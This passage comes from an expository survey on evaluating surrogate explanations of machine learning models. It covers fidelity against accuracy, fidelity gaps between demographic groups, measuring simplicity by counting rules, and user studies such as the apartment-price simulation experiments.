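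Any fault in SHAP also affects ShapGAP. SHAP has to estimate what a model would return if a feature were unknown. One version replaces the unknown feature with values from random applicants. This gives the results above, but it requires running the network on high-earning southerners, who do not exist in the data. Another version uses only applicants who match the known features. The postcode then reveals the income, so both features get +0.25 for an approved applicant, whichever model the analyst is explaining. ShapGAP is therefore 0 and fails to detect the problem it was meant to find.

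### Open language models in place of closed ones

Many of the most widely used language models are closed, meaning that their developers sell access to the outputs but keep the weights private. Researchers who want to study a model's internals therefore use an open model, whose weights they can download, and hope the findings carry over to closed models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested when those findings do carry over. The open models used as surrogates are not simple, and nobody trained them to imitate the closed models, but the question is again whether models that give the same answers do so for the same reasons.

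They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families at three levels. For predictions, they recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other, in log-odds. For attributions, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed. They could compare mechanisms directly only in open models, where they used internal signals such as attention.

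On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the median squared correlation between two models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the figure for attributions to 0.168. Across seven test settings, pairs of models agreed more on predictions than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

The models' mechanisms were also a poor guide to one another's attributions. On BoolQ, the open models' attention fell on much the same parts of the text (median squared correlation 0.904), but one model's attention predicted almost nothing about another model's attributions (0.002). Deleting a sentence changed the models' internal states by similar amounts (0.843) but in different directions (0.201).

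The gap between predictions and attributions is less clear than 360 out of 385 suggests. Two models that usually answer correctly will have high log-odds on questions whose answer is yes and low log-odds on the rest. Their predictions will therefore correlate over the whole set, even if neither model's confidence reveals anything about the other's within each group. Attributions get no such boost because each is a difference between two versions of the same question. Chlenski and colleagues separated the groups:

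| BoolQ questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models were right, their sentence attributions agreed more closely than their confidence did. Selecting those questions also narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself lowers the correlation between predictions, so the last two rows exaggerate the reversal. The moderate agreement on attributions over all questions, 0.451, is more reliable evidence. It is well above the 0.175 for shuffled attributions and far below the score for repeated measurements, which was at least 0.913, so noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

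An average over all questions also hides cases in which the open model is a good guide to the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o, both old models by late 2026. On the third of questions where a single part of the prompt most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the other questions, Qwen's rate was 47%. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident did not improve the rate.

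Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on the specific claim a researcher wants to make. To identify which sentence GPT-4o relied on, for example, a researcher can delete sentences and query GPT-4o directly, because this requires only its output probabilities. Like other deletion tests, this method tests the model on unnatural inputs. The study covers only questions with a fixed set of answers, whereas people mostly use language models to write free text.

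### Faithful to the network, but no more accurate than a simple formula

Eshbaugh's experiments with linear surrogates show how much of a network's accuracy a faithful surrogate can lose. Eshbaugh measures fidelity by the linearity score λ(*f*), the R² of the best linear surrogate against the network *f*. A score near 1 means the network's outputs are almost a weighted sum of its inputs, even if the true relationship in the data is curved.

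Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, compared each surrogate with an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the true answers. The last three columns give each model's R² against those answers.

| Dataset | Linearity score | Network | Surrogate | Direct linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical insurance costs | 0.919 | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Strength of concrete | 0.666 | 0.859 | 0.582 | 0.594 |
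| Californian house prices | 0.697 | 0.791 | 0.566 | 0.576 |
| Artificial curve | −0.011 | 0.976 | −0.014 | −0.008 |

The artificial curve, *x* sin *x* with some noise, is symmetrical around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and explains none of its variation. On the three real datasets, the surrogates lost all or nearly all of the network's advantage over the direct linear model, and on concrete and house prices they did slightly worse than that model.

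The insurance surrogate, the most faithful of the surrogates, tied with the direct model. Eshbaugh's results table lists an R² of 0.7835 for the surrogate and 0.7836 for the direct model, and the surrogate averaged 0.7832 over five repeated runs. The text describes the surrogate as worse and gives its R² as 0.67, but this appears to be a slip, since 0.67 is the linearity score for concrete.

On the training data, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs cannot predict the true answers with lower squared error than a linear model fitted directly to those answers by least squares. Least squares finds the linear formula with the lowest squared error, and the surrogate is just another linear formula.

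A short calculation shows how much accuracy to expect. Suppose the network returns the true average outcome for every input, so that its remaining errors are pure noise. The surrogate's squared error is then the network's squared error plus the squared disagreement between the two models. Dividing by the variance of the true answers gives

*R*²(surrogate) = λ(*f*) × *R*²(network)

For insurance, this predicts 0.919 × 0.867 ≈ 0.80, close to the observed 0.78. The predictions for concrete and house prices, 0.57 and 0.55, are also within 0.02 of the observed values. Even with a linearity score of 0.92, the missing 8% accounts for most of the network's advantage over the direct model, because that advantage was only about 10% of the network's R².

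By Zhou's distinction between explaining a network and replacing it, an explanation with high fidelity need not predict accurately. But a manager who reads the insurance formula to learn why the network predicts costs so well will not find out, because the formula contains almost none of what the network adds to a simple linear model. The manager could discover this by fitting the direct model, which takes seconds.

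In a later experiment on the Californian data, Eshbaugh compared the models on unfamiliar inputs by training them on the middle 80% of the income range, then testing them on that range and on the poorest and richest tenths. The errors below are root-mean-squared errors, converted to dollars.

| Income range | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 10% | 0.289 | $54,800 | $67,600 |
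| Middle 80% | 0.651 | $51,900 | $71,800 |
| Richest 10% | 0.675 | $92,700 | $84,100 |

The linearity score was almost the same in the middle and at the top, but the network was more accurate in the middle and the surrogate was more accurate at the top. Fidelity therefore didn't show which model to trust. As Bewley argued, the surrogate's smaller error at the top is a drawback in an explanation because it may hide the network's mistakes about expensive areas.

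### High on average, low for some groups

Suppose the bank's surrogate has 95% fidelity on 900 city applicants and 65% on 100 rural ones. Its overall fidelity is 92%, which matches neither group's fidelity.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, presented at the FAccT conference on fairness in computing, measured such differences in two ways. One is the gap between overall fidelity and the fidelity for the worst-served group, which for the bank is 27 percentage points. The other is the average difference between pairs of groups, which is 30 points. (It is the same idea as per-class agreement, with people grouped by sex or race instead of by the network's answer.)

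They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets and explained both with LIME, SHAP, a sparse decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. They kept a tenth of the data out of all training and scored the explanations on it. The table gives the gaps for the neural networks, in percentage points of agreement.

| Prediction and groups | LIME, worst group | LIME, between groups | Tree, worst group | Tree, between groups |
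|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, by sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

Overall fidelity was above 84% for every local explanation, so the larger gaps were hard to detect from the averages. When the original model was logistic regression, LIME's gaps were at most 2.4 points, presumably because LIME's linear formulas suit a nearly linear model.

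The group with the lowest fidelity can be the majority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity for one sex was 6.9 points below the average and 20.6 points below its fidelity for the other sex. Both gaps can hold only if the sex with lower fidelity makes up about two thirds of the records, which in this dataset means men.

SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its values add up to the original model's output by construction. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted it to a few features, as designers often do to keep explanations short. LIME's gaps also grew with fewer features.

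A surrogate with equal fidelity for two groups can still misrepresent how fairly a model treats them. Suppose the bank's network approves 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. A surrogate refuses ten of the approved men and approves ten of the refused women. Its fidelity is 90% for both sexes, but it approves 60 of each, so it doesn't show the network's 20-point difference. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the surrogate changes the difference in approval rates by exactly the difference between the groups' average signed errors. Here those errors are −10 points for men and +10 for women. An auditor should therefore report the direction of the disagreements in each group as well as their number. Someone can also deliberately build a surrogate that agrees closely with a model but hides the features that matter.

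Balagopalan and colleagues tried several remedies. Refitting LIME's formulas with extra weight on the samples the formulas had got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but not on the reoffending dataset. Balancing the groups before fitting the trees made little difference on most datasets.

They also retrained the bar-exam network to treat racial groups more equally. This cut the tree's average fidelity gap between groups from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the gap in AUROC, another measure of fidelity, did not shrink. It was 5.8 points before retraining and 7.0 after. AUROC is the chance that the surrogate scores a random student the network predicts will pass above a random student it predicts will fail. Because the dataset is heavily imbalanced, a surrogate can match the network's predictions for most students and still rank them badly.

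To estimate the practical effect, they simulated an admissions officer who relies on such explanations. With about 60,000 law school applicants a year in the United States, unequal fidelity alone led to more than 200 wrong decisions. They caution that their figures for how people respond to explanations come from studies of a different task.

Balancing the data may do little to close the gap because small samples are often not its main cause. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) generated artificial data, varying one possible cause at a time, and used LIME to explain the resulting models. Making one group scarce in the training data produced a gap of at most 1.6 points. Removing part of one group's range of values produced a gap of up to 4.5 points. The largest gap, 27.6 points, occurred with a neural network when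 the relationship between a feature and the outcome differed strongly between the groups, as it would if longer working hours raised men's incomes but not women's. With logistic regression, the same change produced a gap of less than 1 point.

On the real income data, Mhasawade and colleagues found gaps between men and women of 4.6 to 7.8 points even when they trained the models on equal numbers of each. The gaps for the neural networks, 6.7 and 7.8 points, were much smaller than the 20.6 points in the 2022 study, although both teams used LIME on the same dataset. A gap measured for one network and one set of LIME settings may therefore not hold for others.

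Explanations that make no predictions can also serve groups unequally. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, applied six attribution methods to five language models, all small by current standards, and scored the attributions on seven measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity. Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference in scores between male and female inputs, and in 54.8% the difference was at least a fifth of a standard deviation. When the researchers trained two of the models from scratch on balanced sentence pairs, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence about a man, more than 80% of runs still showed a significant difference.

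They attribute much of this to the explanation methods, but the sentence pairs can't show that gender is the cause. The models' task was to identify the gender, so every comparison between male and female sentences also compared a model's two answers. Attributions might differ just as much between any two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

Predicting reoffending from COMPAS records is a better test because gender is only one of several features in the records. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differed significantly between men and women in 63% of the COMPAS runs. The figure was below 40% with softer versions of the two measures, which fade each word in proportion to its importance instead of deleting it. Some of the apparent inequality may therefore come from how the measures remove words.

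## Measuring simplicity by counting rules

A surrogate could agree with the bank's network on every applicant, for the right reasons and equally well for every group, and still be hard to understand because it has 4,000 rules. Fidelity scores don't measure comprehensibility, which Craven and Shavlik called "problematic to measure" when they introduced TREPAN. They measured the size of their trees instead and took it as representative of comprehensibility. Many researchers have done the same. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who reviewed 89 papers on extracting rules from networks, define comprehensibility as the ability to understand the rules, measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

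Counting rules takes little effort and requires no volunteers, and two people who count the same list by the same convention get the same answer. In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) limit the length of their rules to keep them comprehensible, but they don't measure comprehensibility because that would require experiments with people.

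### The usual counts

An analyst can draw the bank's five-rule list as a tree of four questions, each of which settles the decision or leads to the next question. The table gives the usual counts for the list and the tree.

| Count | Meaning | Bank's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | lines in the list, including the final "otherwise" | 5 |
| Total conditions | tests in all the rules together | 4 |
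| Conditions per rule | total conditions divided by rules | 0.8 |
| Internal nodes | questions in the tree | 4 |
| Leaves | end points of the tree | 5 |
| Depth | questions on the longest path | 4 |
| Average path length | questions an average applicant passes through | 2.8 |

Ana, Ben, Carla, David and Eva pass through 3, 1, 2, 4 and 4 questions, so the average path length is 2.8. For a linear formula, the usual count is the number of non-zero weights, which is the number of features the formula uses.

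DFKI's catalogue also lists counts for other kinds of explanation, such as the number of words in a written reason or the file size in bytes. For a feature attribution, evaluators often count the features whose influence exceeds a threshold. If an attribution gives Ana's payment record 0.35, her debts 0.20 and her income 0.10, the count is three at a threshold of 0.05 and two at 0.15.

Schaaf and colleagues treat average path length as equivalent to the average length of the rules written out from each path of the tree. That is true only if longer and shorter rules cover equal numbers of inputs, or if the analyst weights each rule by the number of inputs it covers. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants have missed a payment, and ten reach each of the other four leaves. The average path length falls to 1.9, but the average length of the written-out rules is still 2.8. The average number of conditions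 per rule can also mislead, because adding a one-condition rule to a set of long rules lowers the average while making the set longer.

### Nodes and symbols in TREPAN's trees

Craven and Shavlik counted each tree's internal nodes and the symbols inside them. A question about a single feature counts as one symbol, and a question of the form "do at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold?" counts as *n*. They compared TREPAN with two algorithms that learn from the true answers. C4.5 asks about one feature at a time, while ID2-of-3 asks *m*-of-*n* questions, as TREPAN does. The figures are averages over several trees.

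| Task | TREPAN nodes | TREPAN symbols | C4.5 nodes | C4.5 symbols | ID2-of-3 nodes | ID2-of-3 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 48.8 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 47.5 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 | 155.0 | 66.0 | 455.3 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 77.3 |

On the heart data, TREPAN's trees are simpler than C4.5's if you count nodes (11.8 against 17.5) but more complex if you count symbols (20.8 against 17.5). On the protein-coding data, TREPAN's trees are simpler by both counts, with 10 nodes against 155 and 36 symbols against 155. The two counts diverge most for ID2-of-3, whose protein-coding trees have fewer than half as many nodes as C4.5's but almost three times as many symbols.

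Craven and Shavlik argued from these figures that TREPAN's trees were as comprehensible as conventional ones. If size is a fair guide, the protein-coding result suggests that TREPAN's trees were more comprehensible, and the symbol counts for heart disease and voting are close enough to support the original claim. The promoter result fits less well, because TREPAN used more than twice as many symbols there as C4.5. The 15-node limit also helped keep TREPAN's node counts low, whereas Craven and Shavlik used cross-validation to decide how far to prune the other trees.

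### One function in several notations

Suppose a surrogate approves anyone who meets at least five of ten conditions, such as owning a home or having no missed payments. A TREPAN tree can represent this rule as one node with ten symbols.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that *m*-of-*n* rules can also take the form of ordinary if-then rules. Any five of the ten conditions are enough for approval, so the ordinary version needs a rule for every set of five:

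10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

If every combination of conditions can occur, the analyst can't drop any of these rules, because some applicant might meet only the five conditions in that rule. With five conditions in each rule, the set has 1,260 conditions.

A tree that tests one condition at a time can stop only after five yeses or six noes. It has 252 leaves for approval and 210 for refusal, or 462 in total. A tree of yes-or-no questions always has one fewer question than it has leaves, so this one has 461 questions. Its depth is only 10, because no applicant would face more than ten of them.

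The size of this surrogate is therefore 1, 10, 252, 461 or 1,260, depending on the notation and what is counted, although every version makes the same decision about every applicant. A clerk would probably ignore the notations and just count the conditions each applicant meets.

The effect doesn't require unusual rules. The bank's list is short partly because each "otherwise" implies that the earlier conditions weren't met, so later rules don't have to repeat them. The analyst could instead write five rules that each make sense alone. Rule 4 would then be "if the applicant has missed no payments, debts are at most half of income, income is at most $40,000 and the applicant has held the job for five years or more, approve". Or she could list only the two sets of conditions that lead to approval and refuse everyone else.

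| Version of the bank's list | Rules | Total conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered list, read from the top | 5 | 4 |
| Five self-contained rules | 5 | 14 |
| Two approval rules, otherwise refuse | 3 | 6 |

The last version has the fewest rules and the ordered list has the fewest conditions. A customer who wants to see the rule that applies to her might well prefer the version with 14 conditions, because she needs to read only one line.

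In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of explaining random forests, including trees, rule sets and a linear formula. They described complexity as "one surrogate for interpretability" and needed a scale that covered several notations, so they counted one unit for each split in a tree, each condition in a rule and each coefficient in the linear formula.

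However, their scale counts only the splits for GUIDE and SLIM, two methods that grow a tree and put a separate linear formula in each leaf. A SLIM tree with one split and a 20-feature formula in each of its two leaves would have a complexity of 1, although a reader would have to study 40 weights, while a linear surrogate with 20 features would have a complexity of about 20. The omission matters because SLIM was the strongest method overall at reproducing the forests' numerical predictions. Mairhöfer and colleagues also use a score that combines prediction error with a penalty for each unit of complexity, and the penalty doesn't cover the leaf formulas either.

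Even trees of the same form can get different counts. CTree and MOB both produce a single tree with a constant prediction in each leaf, but the definitions classify CTree as a tree-based method and MOB as a rule-based one. Read literally, the definitions give a tree with eight leaves, each three splits from the top, a complexity of 7 if CTree produced it (one for each split) and 24 if MOB did (three conditions for each of eight rules).

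### What a condition can contain

Counts also treat all conditions as equally easy to understand. The logic programs that Townsend and colleagues extracted from image-recognition networks are a good test of this assumption. They trained a network on each set of three kinds of road scene and reported the size of each program. They measured interpretability by the total number of conditions, reasoning that larger programs take longer to read and understand. The last column below shows the average number of conditions per rule.

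| Road scenes | Variables | Rules | Total conditions | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, driveway, forest | 50 | 31 | 171 | 5.5 |
| Desert, driveway, highway | 44 | 32 | 176 | 5.5 |
| Desert, driveway, street | 44 | 34 | 183 | 5.4 |
| Desert, forest, highway | 48 | 36 | 196 | 5.4 |
| Desert, forest, street | 33 | 25 | 127 | 5.1 |
| Desert, highway, street | 42 | 36 | 194 | 5.4 |
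| Driveway, forest, highway | 47 | 31 | 167 | 5.4 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 47 | 33 | 181 | 5.5 |
| Driveway, highway, street | 47 | 36 | 197 | 5.5 |
| Forest, highway, street | 56 | 34 | 185 | 5.4 |

The number of conditions per rule hardly varies, probably more because of a setting than because of the networks. Townsend and colleagues limited the depth of the trees behind the rules, so each rule could have at most six conditions. The number of variables is more informative. The program for forests, highways and streets has fewer conditions than the one for driveways, highways and streets, but its reader has to learn 56 terms instead of 47.

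Each term is one of the network's filters, a component that responds to some visual pattern. A filter counts as "on" for an image if its response is stronger than its average over the training images. Townsend and colleagues labelled each filter by hand after looking at the ten training images that activated it most strongly. With these labels, one rule is "if there is a crowd and no grass, the scene is a street". Before the labelling, its conditions were written as "LW and not SG", but the rule's size was the same, two conditions.

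Some labels were doubtful. Another rule classifies a scene as a desert road if there is grass but no tree trunks, no tree tops and no "TreesMisc". The images behind the "TreesMisc" label mostly showed forests with something in the centre, such as a car, a lake or some planks. Townsend and colleagues suggest that the filter may respond to a regularity that people don't readily see. The rule is short, with only four conditions, but nobody could look at a new photograph and say with confidence whether "TreesMisc" was present.

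A single condition can also contain a lot of arithmetic. In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) convert neural networks into trees whose questions combine several features, and report the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. In such a tree, "0.3 × debts − 0.2 × income + 4 × missed payments is above 12" counts as one condition. They warn that a more compressed set of rules is not necessarily easier to interpret or more useful, since it may be less faithful, and note that a neural network can be a very compact representation and still need explaining.

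Conditions drawn from text or online behaviour can be easy to check but mean little to a reader. Ramon and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which liking the Facebook page "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. A rule with only that condition would be very short, but its connection to intelligence would be unclear. It would also apply to very few people, because users in that study liked an average of 170 pages out of 55,814. Ramon and colleagues therefore group pages into broader features, such as an interest in machine learning. These may be more meaningful, but a count of conditions then doesn't include the pages inside each group.

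### Objections to size as the only measure

Michael Pazzani objected in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only factor. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim take up this criticism in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019). Experiments since 2000 on whether people find smaller models more comprehensible have had mixed results. Even if short rules always turned out to be easier to follow, that would not show that size is the only factor.

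Fürnkranz and colleagues show why by separating three aspects of interpretability. A model is syntactically interpretable if a person can understand and apply it, epistemically interpretable if it fits what the person already knows, and pragmatically interpretable if it serves the person's purpose. Their example of a model that is only syntactically interpretable is a rule that anyone can apply but nobody would believe: the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones.

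The size of a rule set mainly measures its syntactic simplicity. The useless surrogate that approves every applicant has no conditions, so by any count it is the simplest possible explanation of the bank's network. Two rules of equal length can also differ in how well they fit a reader's knowledge. Pazzani and colleagues found in 2001 that experts were more willing to accept rules in which each feature counted in the expected direction. A loan officer would presumably be reluctant to accept "if income is above $90,000, refuse", although it is as short as any of the bank's rules.

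Alex Freitas, who reviewed comprehensible classifiers, likewise listed several drawbacks of size as a single measure. One is that a model can be too small. Doctors may reject a simple, readable decision tree because they think it can't represent a complex medical situation. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, cite this as an example of poor usability, which they distinguish from interpretability. That seems right, since the doctors have understood the tree well enough to distrust it. The example is a good argument against using size to predict whether people will accept an explanation, but a weaker one against using it to predict whether they can read it.

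Bibal and Frénay say that size is easy to formalise but can hardly compare models of different types. The nodes of a decision tree and the nodes of a neural network, for instance, are different things that share a name. This problem largely disappears when two surrogates use the same notation and the same features, so counting rules is a reasonable way to compare them. If the analyst adds three rules to the end of the bank's list, anyone who reads the longer list has to read everything in the shorter one plus the three new rules. When two lists contain different rules, the shorter one is less certain to be simpler. A list of 5 rules is still very likely to be easier to follow than a list of 500 about the same features, but a difference between 5 and 6 rules is only weak evidence of which list is simpler.

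Counting rules cannot show when a list becomes too long, because that depends on the reader. Bibal and Frénay found almost no connection in the literature between researchers who measured simplicity by counting and those who surveyed users. The first group did not check its counts against users' answers, and the second did not use those answers to develop better counts.

### Size in papers from 2026

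Recent papers still choose among the old counts, and sometimes treat them as interchangeable. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends choosing a surrogate much as LIME does, by adding a simplicity penalty to a measure of the surrogate's disagreement with the original model. It suggests basing the penalty on sparsity, tree depth, the number of rules or the number of active concepts. Which of these is used can change which surrogate is chosen. For the surrogate that approves anyone who meets five of ten conditions, the one-question-at-a-time tree has a depth of only 10 but 462 paths, so a penalty on depth would be mild and a penalty on rules would be severe.

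Reporting several counts together partly helps. *Bern2Edge* (2026), which turns networks into rules for small hardware devices, reports fidelity along with the number of rules, the average number of conditions per rule and the share of inputs the rules cover. Some of its rule sets have between 24 and 46 rules. The procedure limits rules to a depth of two, so a low average number of conditions is again partly a result of that setting.

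*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* shows why one count isn't enough. On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, its method produced 72 rules and the rival method 445. The average rule length was nearly the same, at 9.49 and 9.64 conditions, so the totals come to roughly 680 and 4,290 conditions. The new method's ten rules with the widest coverage applied to 85.5% of the papers, compared with 20.4% for the rival's top ten, so someone with time for only ten rules would learn far more from the new set.

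The conditions in these rules are harder to check than their number suggests. Each one tests whether a certain word belongs to a minimal set of words, in the paper and its neighbours, that is enough to determine the model's classification. Knowing that the word appears in the paper or in one that it cites is not enough, so the reader has to run an algorithm to find the set before checking any condition. On PubMed, a larger citation network, the rules average only 4.21 conditions, but the median set behind them has 292 entries, each a particular word in a particular paper.

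*AtomEx* avoids much of this difficulty by defining a condition the same way in every model. It compares its scorecards with conventional scoring systems, weighted formulas and decision trees that use one to six conditions. Each condition is a threshold on the area of the image that a group of visual features covers, so a reader checks the same kind of fact whichever model she uses. The count still leaves out how she combines the answers, so a model with three conditions gets the same count whether she has to add whole-number points or weights with several decimal places.

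## Testing explanations with people

To find out whether loan officers can follow the bank's five rules, an analyst has to give the rules to some loan officers and watch how they use them. She can set several kinds of task, which measure different things.

| Test | What the participant does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Application | works out which decision the rules give for new applicants | share of correct answers |
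| Simulation | predicts the network's output | share of correct predictions, or average error |
| Error detection | decides whether to accept the network's output | share of right decisions |
| Response time | does any of these tasks against the clock | seconds per question |
| Stated preference | chooses the more convincing of two explanations | rating |
| Trust | fills in a questionnaire, or answers before and after seeing the network's output | rating, or how often the participant switches to the network's answer |

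Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility by the application test: one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. Simulation is a harder test for a surrogate, because a reader can apply the rules perfectly and still predict the network's output wrongly. Suppose readers apply a list correctly on a share *q* of applicants, the list's fidelity is φ, and the readers' slips are unrelated to the list's disagreements with the network. With two possible answers, their predictions of the network's output are right on a share

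*q*φ + (1 − *q*)(1 − φ)

The second term covers cases where a slip cancels a disagreement. If *q* and φ are both 90%, the simulation score is 82%. But readers who never slip would also score 82% with a list whose fidelity is 82%. An analyst who wants to know whether to rewrite the rules or extract better ones should therefore ask readers for the list's answer and the network's answer separately.

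She also needs a control group that sees no explanation, because a volunteer who always guesses "approve" will usually be right if the network approves most applicants.

### Guessing what a price model will predict

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind with 3,800 people in total. Their model was a linear formula for apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. One version used two features (bathrooms and floor area) and another used eight, but both gave the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for the ordinary apartments in the test.

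The first experiment had 1,250 participants in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were randomly assigned to five groups. Two groups saw the model's formula and weights, one for a two-feature version and the other for an eight-feature version. Another two groups saw only the predictions of these same versions, so the model was a black box to them. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment.

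The groups with a model went through these steps:

1. They read the instructions and answered a question about how many features the model used.
2. For each of ten practice apartments, they saw the model's prediction, estimated the price themselves and then saw the real price.
3. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict.
4. They then saw its prediction and estimated what the apartment had sold for.

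The score for step 3 is the simulation error, |*m* − *u*|, where *m* is the model's prediction and *u* is the participant's guess at it. Someone who guesses $1.0 million when the model predicts $1.2 million has an error of $200,000. The researchers averaged the error over the first ten test apartments. The black-box groups are the control for simulation because they could learn about the model only from its past predictions. The group without a model is the control for the price estimates.

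People who saw the two-feature formula had the lowest simulation error, as the researchers had predicted. People who saw the eight-feature formula had the highest error, higher even than people who saw no formula, although the eight-feature formula described the model exactly and so had perfect fidelity. The researchers had not planned to compare the eight-feature formula with no formula, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth.

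Being able to predict the model did not change how people used it. People given the two-feature formula made estimates no closer to the model's predictions than people given the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people could detect the model's errors. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced by adding $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this weight in the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw only the black box, even though seeing the weight might be expected to help them spot the problem.

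Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd floor plan, and two later experiments support this. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw the formula in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. For the bank, this suggests asking a loan officer for her own view of an applicant before showing her the network's decision and the rules.

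### Longer explanations take longer to use

The apartment experiments compared only two lengths. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied several kinds of complexity separately. They wrote rule sets by hand about imaginary aliens' food preferences or medical treatment, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules (simulation), checked a given recommendation (verification), or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was correct (counterfactual).

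The table gives the estimated effect of each change on response time and on a difficulty rating from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

| Change to the rules | Seconds, medicine | Seconds, recipes | Difficulty, medicine | Difficulty, recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 | +1.6 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 | +0.18 | +0.25 |
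| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 | +0.06 | +0.07 |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added 8 or 9 seconds, and going from one new concept to five added about 24. The effects of repetition were not statistically significant. The text and the table differ on which domain had a significant effect of length on time, but the estimates for the two domains are similar.

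A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. The bank's analyst could define "stretched" as "debts exceed half of income, or the applicant has missed a payment", and then use the word in several rules. This shortens the rules and lowers the number of conditions, so the rules would score better on a count of conditions. Yet Lage and colleagues' participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules repeated the full combination each time, perhaps because they did not have to look up a definition elsewhere on the screen.

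The table makes the comparison between lines and concepts look more even than it is, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skim the extra lines for the one that applied. Readers who have to check the whole list, perhaps for signs of discrimination, will probably need more than a second for each extra line.

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) found the same ordering in an earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, which used only verification. The two studies used the same aliens and had most of their researchers in common, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

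None of the changes in the table had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think any difficulty therefore showed up as slower responses rather than mistakes. Their screening probably also helped keep accuracy stable. They analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because they excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already follow such rules, and longer rules might well have caused more mistakes among the others.

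According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) did find that people answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence when models were larger, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) timed people as they used decision trees to classify cases, explain classifications and perform other tasks, and found a clear relationship between a tree's complexity and its comprehensibility.

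### Two things a count leaves out

Size is only one influence on how well people use rules. Wang (2017), in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, asked 66 students on a machine-learning course to apply five kinds of rule model to new cases. The models predicted whether credit card customers would default. Each student used one model of each kind on two customers.

The students made the most mistakes with an ordered rule list. It had 15 conditions on average, while three of the four unordered models had more (17, 23 and 35). Wang suggests that the chain of "else if" made the list harder to follow. Size did affect speed. Students took less than half as long with the smallest model, which had 10 conditions, as with the two largest. However, Wang designed the smallest model, and the test was short, with only two questions per model.

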